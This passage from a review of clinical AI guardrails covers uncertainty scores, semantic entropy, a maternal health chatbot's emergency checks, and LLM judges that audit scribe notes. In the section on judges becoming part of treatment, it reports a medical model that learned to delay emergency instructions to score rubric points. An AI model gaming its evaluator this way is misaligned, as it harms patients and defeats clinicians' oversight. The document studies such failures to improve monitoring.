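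Hakim and colleagues hope such a guardrail will let companies state in advance that certain errors cannot occur. Twenty narratives are too few to support such a claim, and the check covers only one kind of error. A narrative would still pass if it named the right two drugs but attributed the reaction to the wrong one, or if it gave the right drug at the wrong dose.

The third guardrail flags text the model was uncertain about. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The guardrail calculates the entropy of these probabilities at each step and highlights the 10% of tokens in the narrative with the highest entropy. Because the cut-off is a fixed percentage, a narrative with no errors gets as many highlights as a bad one of the same length.

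Entropy averaged over a whole narrative was also higher in the narratives that experts judged accurate, when it should have been lower. A reviewer who read only the most uncertain narratives would have seen the better ones. Hakim and colleagues suggest that the model was more confident in the cases it was likely to get wrong. They showed the highlights on one example but didn't measure how many errors they would cover across many narratives.

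### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Token probabilities work better when the whole answer is one token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports that they separated GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones on medical licensing questions with an AUC of 0.87.

The probability a model gives a sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks as the sentence gets longer. Averaging over the tokens corrects for length, but the score still depends on wording. If a model is certain of a fact and equally likely to write it in four ways, each version gets a probability of at most 25%. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) tested ten open models on 1,810 clinical questions with long-form answers and found that scores based on token probabilities generally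 did poorly.

A hospital can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which works even with a black-box model. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tried this on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. In a second test, they replaced the correct option with "insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Wrong with high confidence | Chose "insufficient information" in the second test |
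|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 3.4% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 18.0% | 38% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 22.2% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 49.8% | 24% |

The fourth column gives shares of all questions, and the study defines high confidence as above 80%. A guardrail that flagged every answer at or below 80% confidence would catch about 80% of GPT-5's errors but only 17% of GPT-4o's. It would probably also flag many of GPT-5's correct answers, since GPT-5's average confidence was 81%, but the study doesn't report how many.

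GPT-5's stated confidence was the most accurate, but the model rarely abstained. The second test may be a little unfair, because the question still contained enough information and only the list of options was incomplete. A doctor might also pick the closest remaining option. GPT-5's average confidence fell to 69%, so a guardrail could have used the stated confidence even when the model gave an answer. Warnings in the prompt that clinical details might be missing barely changed GPT-5's confidence.

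The calibration of stated confidence varies widely among newer models too. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test outside medicine, Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the worst. A hospital that changes its model therefore has to retest the confidence score before relying on its old cut-off.

### Semantic entropy

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) measures uncertainty about meaning and ignores differences in wording. The method has a three-step version for black-box models.

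1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with the usual randomness in its choice of words.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, which a language model judges.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, where p_c is the share of answers in group c:

semantic entropy = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

One of their examples is the question of which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The correct answer is KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes answers KRAS G12D, which is a different mutation. Suppose that seven of ten answers give G12C in various wordings, two give G12D and one names another protein. With natural logarithms, the semantic entropy is

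−(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The score is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing and 2.30 if they all mean different things. A method that compared only the words would give 2.30 if all ten answers were worded differently, even if they meant the same thing. The score is not the chance of being wrong. Two groups of five answers would score 0.69, lower than 0.80, even though the most common answer would have only half the votes.

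Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on wording. The models date from 2023, and only one of the five question sets was biomedical. The grouping step also makes mistakes, as when it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and raised a false alarm.

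The method also requires a lot of computation. *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* describes a test in which GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered each question about a medical image 15 times. The same model then compared every pair of answers, or 105 pairs per question.

Long texts cause a further problem. If ten versions of a discharge summary each differ in some detail, each goes into its own group and the score is 2.30, whether or not the differences matter. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) found that the number of groups rises with the length of the answers. Farquhar and colleagues handle longer passages by splitting them into single claims, writing questions that each claim would answer, and scoring the answers to those questions. This worked on short biographies written by GPT-4. In *Reverse Probing* (2026), a sentence-by-sentence version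 and token entropy both did poorly on clinical summaries.

### When the model repeats its mistake

Semantic entropy measures whether a model's answers to the same question agree with each other. If a model has wrongly learned that sotorasib targets KRAS G12D, ten sampled answers will all give G12D and form one group with a share of 1. Since log 1 = 0, the semantic entropy is 0, the same score as for a correct answer repeated ten times. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and designed the method for "confabulations", wrong answers that change with chance details such as the random seed.

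*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if all 15 sampled answers repeat it. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.88 for detecting inconsistent errors but 0.46 for self-consistent ones. An AUC below 0.5 makes sense because self-consistent errors have the lowest possible entropy, which correct answers can only match or exceed. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.58 on common misconceptions, which models often pick up from human writing.

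Better models may not solve the problem of self-consistent errors, where a model repeats the same wrong answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* cites evidence that these errors stay as common or become more common as models grow, and finds that step-by-step reasoning makes errors more consistent. It also cites a test on very hard science questions in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time even when more than 80% of its answers agreed.

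Radiotherapy departments name organs inconsistently, and *Harmonizing organ-at-risk structure names using open-source large language models* tested models that convert the names to a standard list. With DeepSeek R1, flagging any name for which the model's repeated answers disagreed caught 73% of the errors and raised no false flags. For the other 27%, the model gave the same wrong answer every time. Disagreement between answers was more closely related to errors than the model's stated confidence was.

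Semantic entropy was still the best score overall in the clinical tests by Testoni and Calixto. They grouped answers by the multiple-choice option each one selected, which is easier than grouping free text. The score's reliability depended on the specialty and question type. On paediatric questions, for example, DeepSeek-R1-70B was more accurate than Llama 3.1 70B (89% against 85%) but less well calibrated. A hospital would therefore need to test the score separately in each department that plans to use it.

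### Emergencies in a maternal health chatbot

MATRI is a chatbot that answers questions from pregnant women and new mothers in India over WhatsApp, in English, Hindi and Assamese. *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes three layers that check for emergencies.

1. Fixed patterns search the message for six kinds of emergency, including heavy bleeding, seizures and suicidal thoughts, and for four problems that need care the same day.
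2. If no pattern matches, a small model compares the meaning of the message with 22 descriptions of emergency symptoms. A similarity of at least 0.50 counts as an emergency, and one of at least 0.30 as a same-day problem.
3. If the message passes both layers, a language model writes an answer from medical guidelines and starts it with a label for urgency. A program reads the label before the user sees anything.

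In an emergency, the user gets only a fixed message written by experts, with a helpline number or an instruction to seek care immediately. For a same-day problem, the chatbot can add a generated answer below the fixed message.

The patterns are easy to inspect, so their gaps are easy to find. To avoid false alarms from messages such as "no heavy bleeding", the program ignores a match if a word like "no" or "not" appears in the 50 characters before it. As described, it would also ignore "I am not well, heavy bleeding since morning", and later layers would have to catch it.

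The researchers tested the whole system on 450 expert-designed cases, 150 in each language. It escalated 239 of the 270 cases that needed care and 24 of the 180 that did not. Of the 135 immediate emergencies, it gave the emergency message in 117 (87%), treated 14 as same-day problems and missed 4.

The first two layers produced only 103 of the 263 escalations, so they could have caught at most 38% of the cases that needed care. The language model's own label produced the other 160. The tests used GPT-4-Turbo, but the live service started with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Changing the model doesn't affect how the fixed patterns work, but it may affect the labels, which produced most of the escalations.

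Real messages triggered the fixed responses much less often, with 17 of 781 past user questions doing so. Experts agreed with 15 of those decisions, including all four emergencies, and judged the other two to be overcautious refusals. Experts reviewed only these 17 messages, so the review can't show how many emergencies the system missed among the other 764.

MATRI went live in January 2026, and its reviewers check a filtered set of conversations every week. They look for possible missed emergencies, correct and unnecessary escalations, and guardrail activations. They also record technical faults, such as calculation errors and failures to use earlier messages, along with examples and suggested changes. Jha and colleagues use the reviews to find recurring problems but do not publish error rates from them, partly because clinicians had not confirmed the reviewers' risk labels. The share of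 real emergencies that the live service misses is therefore unknown.

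## Language models that check other language models

A checker has to compare a clinic note with the consultation to tell whether the note leaves out something the patient said. A fixed rule can do this for a few kinds of item, such as drug names, but not for everything that might matter. Developers therefore often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another AI system's output against stated criteria.

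Much of the recent research on judges concerns ambient scribes, products that listen to a consultation and draft the clinician's note. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reports that one vendor's system drafts notes for more than a million consultations a week. The clinician who saw the patient signs each note, but there are far too many notes for a second clinician to review.

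### From a verdict to an action

A judge needs a source, an output and a rubric. The source is whatever the output should match, such as a transcript of the consultation or the patient's record. The rubric lists the criteria, for example that every dose matches the transcript and that the note records any allergy the patient mentioned. The judge compares the output with the source and returns a pass or fail, a score or a list of errors.

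The hospital or vendor decides how to use the judge's verdict. It may only show the verdict beside a note that a clinician will read carefully anyway. It may also use the verdict to send the note to a clinician for closer review, block it, or have the scribe rewrite it using the judge's criticism. Missed errors matter more if clinicians look closely only at the notes the judge flags, because an error in any other note can go straight into the record.

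### Checking one statement at a time

When a judge gives one verdict on a whole document, a serious error can go unnoticed among many correct statements. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a judge that checks each statement separately against the patient's record.

1. A language model splits a summary of a hospital stay into single statements.
2. The same model splits the patient's other notes into single facts, which go into a searchable database.
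3. For each statement, the software retrieves the most relevant facts, up to 50 in the best version.
4. The judge labels the statement "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed", and gives a reason.

In one example, the judge found support for 27 of 30 statements. One of the other three was that staff had intubated the patient because of worsening septic shock. The judge labelled it "not supported" because the nursing notes listed a procedure as the reason. A clinician who sees the label and the notes can quickly resolve the discrepancy.

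Chung and colleagues tested the system on two summaries for each of 100 patients, one written by a clinician and the other by a language model. Three clinicians labelled each of 13,290 statements, and the majority label, with further review of hard cases, served as ground truth. The labelling took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label.

| AI-written summaries, split into | VeriFact's agreement with the ground truth | Clinicians' agreement with each other |
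|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Single claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |

The two columns measure different things, VeriFact's accuracy and clinicians' agreement with each other, so they don't establish Chung and colleagues' suggestion that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician at this task. If two clinicians each gave the correct yes-or-no label 92% of the time and made independent mistakes, they would agree on 0.92² + 0.08², or about 85%, of statements. Clinicians who agree 85% of the time could therefore each be about as accurate as VeriFact.

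The record supported most statements in the AI-written summaries, so the agreement figures are also a poor measure of how many false statements VeriFact catches. Many statements in the clinician-written summaries drew on information missing from the available notes. Agreement on those summaries was only about 79%, even after the researchers merged the two negative labels. They warn that agreement could drop similarly when a clinician adds new information to an AI draft.

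VeriFact treats the patient's record as true, including any old mistakes that staff have copied from note to note. The same language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote the AI summaries, split them into statements and judged them, so it could have repeated its own misreadings. Because VeriFact starts from the statements in the summary, it can't detect omissions.

### Omissions

Omissions may be the most common error in scribe notes. In three audits by human reviewers, they made up 54% to 86% of all errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites those audits and tests whether LLM judges can detect omissions. Fox, the lead author, works at Composo, which builds AI evaluation tools, and the study recommends a method the team designed. The team has released its prompts and the judges' verdicts on the test notes, so others can check the results.

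The researchers built 500 pairs of notes from consultations with actors, simulated encounters and invented scenarios. Each pair contains a clean note and a copy with one fact removed, added or altered. All 98 of the clinician-written notes they examined differed materially from the transcript, so they repaired the notes before introducing errors. The main analysis used 293 pairs with an omission and 202 with added or altered content.

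The researchers tested eight judge designs, covering every combination of three choices: whether the judge checked accuracy alone or accuracy and completeness, whether it answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10, and whether they asked it once or eight times. They measured paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge scored the flawed copy below the clean one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5.

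For added or altered content, the eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94. For omissions, they scored 0.50 to 0.63.

Paired discrimination is also an easier test than real use, where the judge has no clean copy for comparison. On single notes, the two designs that asked for a yes-or-no answer on completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the clean notes. The best scoring design flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean notes. Asking about completeness made the judges flag more notes of both kinds. An automated search for better prompts produced no gain that carried over to new notes.

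These results come from one family of GPT models with reasoning turned off. With a Gemini judge, two of the designs scored 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions, compared with 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content. One of them flagged about 20% of notes with an omission and no more than 4% of clean notes, so a single-prompt judge can be somewhat useful with a different model. Letting the GPT judge reason at length raised one design's omission score from 0.57 to 0.67, but its score on added or altered content also rose.

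### Why a missing fact is hard to find

Omissions are harder for the judge to detect than false statements. If a note wrongly records an aspirin allergy, the judge can search the transcript for that allergy and find no support. If a note leaves out a real allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, the remaining sentences are still correct and give the judge nothing to look up. The judge has to go through the transcript, determine which details belong in the note, and identify the one that is missing. A good note also leaves out most of the conversation, so an omission is not suspicious in itself.

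Fox and colleagues cite a test outside medicine, AbsenceBench, in which models compared an original document with an edited one. The models were good at finding insertions and much worse at finding deletions. AbsenceBench suggests that this is because attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on other parts of its input, has no text to draw on in a gap. Putting a marker wherever text had been removed recovered much of the lost performance. A hospital can't add such markers because it would first need to know where the gaps are.

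People may not have the same weakness. In a study of AI-drafted messages to patients, physicians caught only between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions, and about the same share of the factual errors. The task was different, so the comparison is loose.

### Listing the facts first

The repair is to replace "is anything missing?" with a series of questions about particular facts. Fox and colleagues did this in four steps.

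1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript, about 39 of them, without seeing the note.
2. A second model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades how serious it would be to omit each of the rest.
3. The judge checks whether each fact is in the note.
4. The software flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

The last step matters because an average would hide the omission. One missing fact out of 38 lowers the share of facts present by less than 3 percentage points, and that share varies by about as much among clean notes. On a held-out set of notes, a cut-off on the average caught 7.6% of notes with an omission, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% using the same verdicts. Both methods flagged 2.1% of clean notes.

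A second version does the listing and checking within one long prompt, which the automated prompt search wrote. This version needs a model that can reason at length. The judge scores each note three times, and the software flags the note if at least two scores are below 10 out of 10.

| Method | Discrimination, added or altered content | Discrimination, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
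|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge (accuracy and completeness, scored eight times) | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Four-step check | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single long prompt | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The four-step check costs about $0.45 a note, and each flag identifies the missing fact. The single prompt costs about $0.05, apparently for one run, but gives only a score, so the clinician has to reread the note against the transcript. It isn't clear how much of the four-step check's advantage comes from listing facts, because an ordinary prompt with the same allowance for reasoning discriminated equally well on omissions in the held-out notes. The researchers didn't test whether that prompt could also support a useful cut-off.

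Both methods still miss most omissions, and the researchers chose both flagging rules after seeing some of the results. The severity grades also look too high. A physician on the team graded ten of the facts that had triggered flags and at first called only one critical, though all ten were clinically relevant. After reviewing them again with more context, the physician called six critical.

Neither method works when a fact is missing from one place in the note but stated elsewhere. The four-step check flagged none of 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged four. The omission can still matter even though the note still contains the fact, because the remaining mention was nearly always under a different heading. A doctor who looked only at the allergy list, for instance, would miss an allergy mentioned under the treatment plan.

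The four-step check is also poor at detecting invented content, because an invented sentence doesn't remove any of the facts on the list. VeriFact can detect invented content but not omissions, so a hospital that wants to catch both kinds of error probably needs both checks.

### An audit of three commercial scribes

Real scribe notes can contain several errors at once. In a companion study, *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. One language model flagged 13,678 possible errors in the notes and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models then tried to refute each of these, with a third to break ties, which left 618.

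At least one confirmed error appeared in 177 notes (31.3%). The scribes had no access to a patient record, which would normally supply the patient's name and sex. Excluding invented identities and dates, the error rate is 24.8%.

Two of the products wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations, where none could have taken place. One note listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug nobody had mentioned, instead of ibuprofen. Another listed an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain whose answer about allergies was inaudible in the recording. This could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

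The 31.3% depends heavily on the judges' instructions. In a sample of the possible errors, the same model confirmed 9.3% under the strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error.

Two clinicians agreed that nearly all the confirmed errors they reviewed were real. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a different sample. But they also considered all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be real errors. Either the strict judges reject many real errors, or clinicians tend to accept any proposed error that someone shows them, and it isn't possible to tell which from this study.

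Omissions made up 23.1% of the confirmed errors, far below their share in the human audits. The judges may have undercounted omissions, since they confirmed 6.1% of those proposed, compared with 32.2% of the proposed dose errors.

In the omission study, Fox and colleagues then tested their omission checks on 261 of these notes. The audit had confirmed an omission in 87 and found no error of any kind in the other 174. With the original settings, the four-step check flagged 51.7% of the notes with an omission and 22.4% of those without errors. The single prompt flagged 85.1% of the notes with an omission, but also 44.2% of those without errors, which would be far too many false flags for most clinics.

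With a new cut-off, which the researchers chose using the same notes, the single prompt caught 28 of the 87 omissions with 9 false flags. The best ordinary judge caught 26 with 17 false flags. The single prompt's advantage is much smaller on the real notes than on the artificial pairs. The ordinary judge may have done better on the real notes because many notes with an omission also contained other errors, which it could detect. Some of the false flags may be correct, since the audit probably missed some omissions.

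### High agreement with clinicians, low sensitivity

Developers usually defend a judge by reporting how often it agrees with clinicians. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* describes a judge that sorted AI answers to surgical patients' questions into four categories. It agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.852, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is a good result, and the explicit categories probably helped.

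When unsafe outputs are rare, a judge can agree with clinicians on most outputs and still be useless as a guardrail. Abou Mrad and colleagues constructed an example in which a judge checks whether each of 100 notes preserved an instruction to seek emergency care. The judge disagrees with clinicians on ten notes, missing five errors and raising five false flags. The kappas below are calculated from their counts.

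| | Unsafe notes common | Unsafe notes rare |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe notes caught | 45 of 50 | 0 of 5 |
| Safe notes flagged | 5 of 50 | 5 of 95 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

A judge that passed every note in the second column would match clinicians' ratings 95% of the time but catch no errors. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want developers to publish the full table of counts for each criterion.

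Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an evaluation of a paediatric decision-support system by Gershon and colleagues (2026). The language models acting as judges agreed with physicians when they rated safety on a graded scale. When asked for a pass or fail instead, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. As a guardrail, the best judge would have stopped about one in nine unsafe answers. A cut-off on the graded scale might have worked better, but a hospital would have to test that.

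The choice of model can matter as much as the question it is asked. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models on German hospital documents. When checking letters to cancer patients, the models caught between 13% and 90% of harmful errors, depending on the model and prompt. The model that caught 90% had the lowest overall agreement with experts, which suggests that it also raised many false alarms. A reasoning version of the same model caught only 62%.

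Pakull and colleagues also had the judges choose the better of two discharge summaries. Reversing the order of the summaries changed the judges' choice in 17% to 34% of cases. These changes favoured the AI-written summary more often than the human-written one. A vendor that used such a judge to compare its products with clinicians would get results biased towards its products.

### Panels of judges

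Panels of judges have helped little so far. In the paediatric evaluation, panels of different models agreed with physicians no more closely than the best single judge, and the judges agreed with one another more than with the physicians. *LLM judges align with clinicians on clinical summaries*, a trade article about a 2025 study by Croxford and colleagues, also reports that several judges together did not beat the best one.

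In the scribe audit, adding a judge from a second model family and settling ties in favour of the stricter judge changed the share of notes with a confirmed error by one percentage point. Asking the same judge eight times instead of once improved discrimination on omissions by only 0.04 on average. Extra votes reduce random mistakes but not shared ones. The haemorrhage networks, for example, missed the same bleeds.

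A panel can still be useful for finding cases on which judges disagree, which the hospital can send to a clinician.

### When the judge becomes part of the treatment

Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that a judge is no longer only a measuring instrument once its scores change what patients or clinicians receive. In their example, a scribe's note omits the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. The judge's rubric has no criterion for follow-up instructions, so the note passes and enters the record.

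Suppose the vendor then tries several prompts for the scribe and keeps the one with the highest average score. Including follow-up instructions doesn't raise the score, so the winning prompt may omit them more often than the old one did. A shorter note also contains fewer statements that could be wrong, so a judge that checks only accuracy may give higher scores to a prompt that leaves a lot out. The scores would then rise while the notes became less safe. Training the scribe on the judge's verdicts could have the same effect.

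Redrafting notes until they pass has a milder version of this effect. Suppose 10% of a scribe's drafts have an omission and another 10% have an invented fact. The judge catches 90% of the drafts with invented facts but passes all the others, including those with omissions. The scribe redrafts each failed note, with the same error rates, until it passes. Of the final notes, about 1% have an invented fact and 11% have an omission. The share of notes with an error falls from 20% to about 12%, but nine in ten of the remaining errors are omissions, and the clinician who signs the notes knows that each one has passed a check.

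There is some evidence that systems learn to exploit their judges. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which a model for medical consultations earned points for each item on a rubric. It learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and recovered the lost points by adding advice. Its answers were less appropriate than before training when assessed on separate criteria written by physicians. In another study, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to one judge and 13.1 according to another. It also cut correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

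Because validating the judge is not enough, Abou Mrad and colleagues also want a separate test of each change based on its judgments. The test should compare the new version with the one it would replace, on cases not used in development. The assessors should be independent of the judge's developers and should not know which version produced each output or how the judge scored it. The team should decide in advance what result would be acceptable. A small, reversible change might need only this comparison and a monitored launch, while a risky change that affects many patients would need a prospective study in normal clinical work.

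Testing would take up clinicians' time, which hospitals and vendors use judges to save, but clinicians would review only a sample of cases for each change, not every note. A stronger objection may be that nobody has shown how much testing is enough. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe their requirements as proposals whose feasibility and benefits need testing, and neither of the training studies they cite on this point measured harm to patients. Current practice falls well short of what they propose. In one review of 49 healthcare studies that used judges, 13 had no validation by human experts. Regulators have not settled the matter either, and the FDA has only begun to ask how developers should evaluate an automated supervisor.

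### Silent changes to the judge

When a vendor updates the language model underlying a judge, the hospital has a new judge, even if the product name stays the same and no one at the hospital chose the change. The scribe audit shows how much difference revising the prompt alone can make. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the whole configuration before validation, including the model version, prompts, rubric, example answers and settings.

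To detect later changes in the judge model, the hospital can regularly run it on a fixed set of notes that clinicians have already labelled. If the verdicts shift by more than ordinary randomness would explain, the judge has changed. But a judge can give stable verdicts on old notes and still do badly on new kinds of patient, so clinicians also need to review new cases.

The two checks are most informative together. If clinicians start disagreeing with the judge more often on fresh notes while its verdicts on the old ones stay the same, the cause is more likely a change in the scribe or the patients than in the judge. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest tracking the disagreements with a cumulative-sum chart, which keeps a running total of departures from the expected rate and raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit. This can reveal a steady change too small to notice in any single week.

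### Random review of the notes that pass

To estimate how many errors the judge misses, clinicians have to read a random sample of the notes that passed.

The scribe audit confirmed an omission in about 15% of notes, or 154 in every 1,000. If the single prompt performed as it did on real notes with its new cut-off, it would catch about 50 of these and wrongly flag about 44 other notes. Of the 906 notes that passed, 104 (11%) would have an omission. A review of 100 passed notes should therefore include about 11 with an omission, which a hospital would not discover by looking only at flagged notes.

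A small sample can't establish that a rare error is absent. If 3% of passed notes contain a dangerous error, a random sample of 100 passed notes will include no such errors about 5% of the time. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend reviewing extra notes from high-risk groups but reporting them separately, because mixing them in would distort the estimate for ordinary notes.

Reviewers also need the transcript or recording, since someone who sees only the note may be unable to notice an omission. Reviewers should not know the judge's verdict. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a mammography study in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists, and knowing that a note has passed might similarly make a reviewer less careful. If the judge can block notes, the sample should also include blocked ones, because a false flag can delay a correct note.

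If a review finds that a judge already blocking outputs misses too many errors, switching it off would let through the errors it does catch. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore say a team should verify its fallback before release. For an AI scribe, the fallback could be full clinician review of every note, if the clinic has enough staff.

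## Setting the threshold and passing cases to a clinician

An uncertainty score or a judge's grade has no effect until someone sets the threshold at which the hospital acts. One threshold separates outputs to release from cases to defer to a clinician, and a second can mark out a middle band to release with a warning.

Developers disagree about whether to withhold a doubtful output or show it with a warning. Cardoso and colleagues say that outputs that fail a check "cannot be shown to users", while Stanford's haemorrhage checker shows the doubtful answer with a label of decreased confidence. Withholding an answer stops a radiologist from relying on it. But many withheld answers are correct, and if a correct report of a bleed is withheld, the scan could lose its place at the front of the reading queue.

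### Risk and coverage

Coverage is the share of outputs that a guardrail releases, and risk is the error rate among them. If the guardrail releases every output with a confidence of at least τ, then

coverage(τ) = P(confidence ≥ τ)

risk(τ) = P(output is wrong | confidence ≥ τ)

The risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every possible τ. In the invented example below, a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs, and the guardrail releases the most confident outputs first.

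| Coverage | Outputs released | Errors among them | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 2 | 1.0% |
| 40% | 400 | 8 | 2.0% |
| 60% | 600 | 20 | 3.3% |
| 80% | 800 | 45 | 5.6% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% |

If the guardrail deferred outputs at random, the risk would stay at about 10% at any coverage. A perfect score would rank all 100 errors last, so the risk would be zero at any coverage up to 90%. A real curve lies between these two.

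A good area under the curve can still be misleading. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma Fail* reports an area of 0.456 for one model's outlines, compared with 0.633 for random deferral and 0.436 for a perfect ranking (lower is better). But down to about 80% coverage, the confidence score did no better than a rule that removed the 22 blank outlines. At 70% coverage, the deferred tumours had a median volume of only 1.9 mL, and the released outlines were better largely because their tumours were bigger.

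One kind of error can also be common even when overall accuracy is high. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, releasing only the most confident quarter of answers about images of the digestive tract raised accuracy from 68% to 85%. Specificity for the released answers was 98.5%, but sensitivity was 61%, so they missed about four in ten abnormalities. A hospital should therefore draw separate curves for positive and negative answers.

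### What a missed error costs

The curve shows the available trade-offs, and choosing a point on it requires some view of costs. Let p be the chance that an output is wrong given its score, M the cost of a missed error and R the cost of a review. Releasing the output costs pM on average. Deferring it costs R, if the clinician always gets the case right. Deferral is therefore cheaper when

p > R / M

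If a missed error is as bad as 50 reviews, the hospital should pass any output with more than a 2% chance of being wrong to a clinician. Statisticians have studied rules of this kind since the 1950s. A conformal cut-off is instead based on a target error rate and doesn't take into account how much worse a missed error is than a review.

The same calculation can include warnings. Suppose a warning adds a loss of 0.3 reviews and leads the clinician to catch 60% of errors. The expected loss, measured in reviews, is then 50p for releasing, 0.3 + 20p for warning and 1 for deferring. Releasing has the lowest expected loss when p is below 1%, warning when p is between 1% and 3.5%, and deferring when p is above 3.5%.

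The rule needs a p that is well calibrated for the hospital's own patients. It also needs a value for M, which nobody can measure exactly and which differs between a missed bleed and a false alarm. A practical alternative is to calculate the value of M that each possible cut-off implies.

*AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* provides the figures to do this for breast screening in Norway. The study covered 99,489 examinations, with 688 screen-detected cancers, and considered what would happen if radiologists stopped reading examinations with low AI scores. The last column is calculated from the study's counts.

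| Examinations nobody reads | Number | Cancers among them | Extra examinations skipped per extra cancer missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 1–5 | 55,150 | 15 | 3,677 |
| Scores 1–7 | 70,447 | 21 | 2,550 |
| Scores 1–7, or 1–9 for the densest breasts | 71,715 | 23 | 634 |
| Scores 1–7, or 1–9 for the two densest categories | 76,619 | 33 | 490 |

Compared with the third rule, the last rule skips only 490 more examinations for each additional cancer it misses, although its overall ratio of about 2,300 examinations skipped per missed cancer is similar to the second rule's. A programme should adopt it only if it would accept one more missed cancer to avoid reading 490 examinations. The small numbers of cancers make these ratios uncertain, especially in the last two rows.

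Clinics may instead set the cut-off by how much work they can handle. According to HospiMedica's *AI-Guided Mammogram Triage Speeds Same-Day Breast Cancer Workup*, a team in California used more than 114,000 old mammograms to find a cut-off that would catch enough high-risk women without overwhelming the clinic. In live use, this cut-off selected 525 of about 4,100 women (12.7%) for an immediate reading. How best to set such a threshold is still unclear, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026).

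### One guardrail, two primary models

Suppose a guardrail catches 75% of errors and flags 5% of correct outputs, and the hospital passes every flagged case to a clinician. The table shows the results for 10,000 outputs each from two primary models, one with a 4% error rate and one with a 1% error rate.

| | 4% error rate | 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 400 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 300 | 75 |
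| False flags | 480 | 495 |
| Cases deferred | 780 | 570 |
| Missed errors | 100 | 25 |
| Share of flags that are justified | 38% | 13% |

The better model makes a quarter as many errors, but the number of deferred cases falls by only 27%, because nearly all the remaining flags come from correct outputs. With a better primary model, each flag is therefore less likely to mark an error. By the cost rule, the average flag is still worth reviewing if a missed error costs more than about eight reviews.

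A hospital that upgrades its primary model should therefore test the guardrail again and probably raise the cut-off. The 75% figure may also no longer hold. If the new model has stopped making the obvious errors, the remaining ones may be harder for the checker to catch.

### CoDoC and learned deferral

The cost rule assumed that the clinician is always right. If the clinician would get the case wrong with probability h, deferring costs R + hM, and it is cheaper only when

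p − h > R / M

A hospital should defer a case to a clinician when the clinician is sufficiently more reliable than the model on that case. These may not be the cases on which the model is least certain. Learned deferral uses past data to predict which cases to defer.

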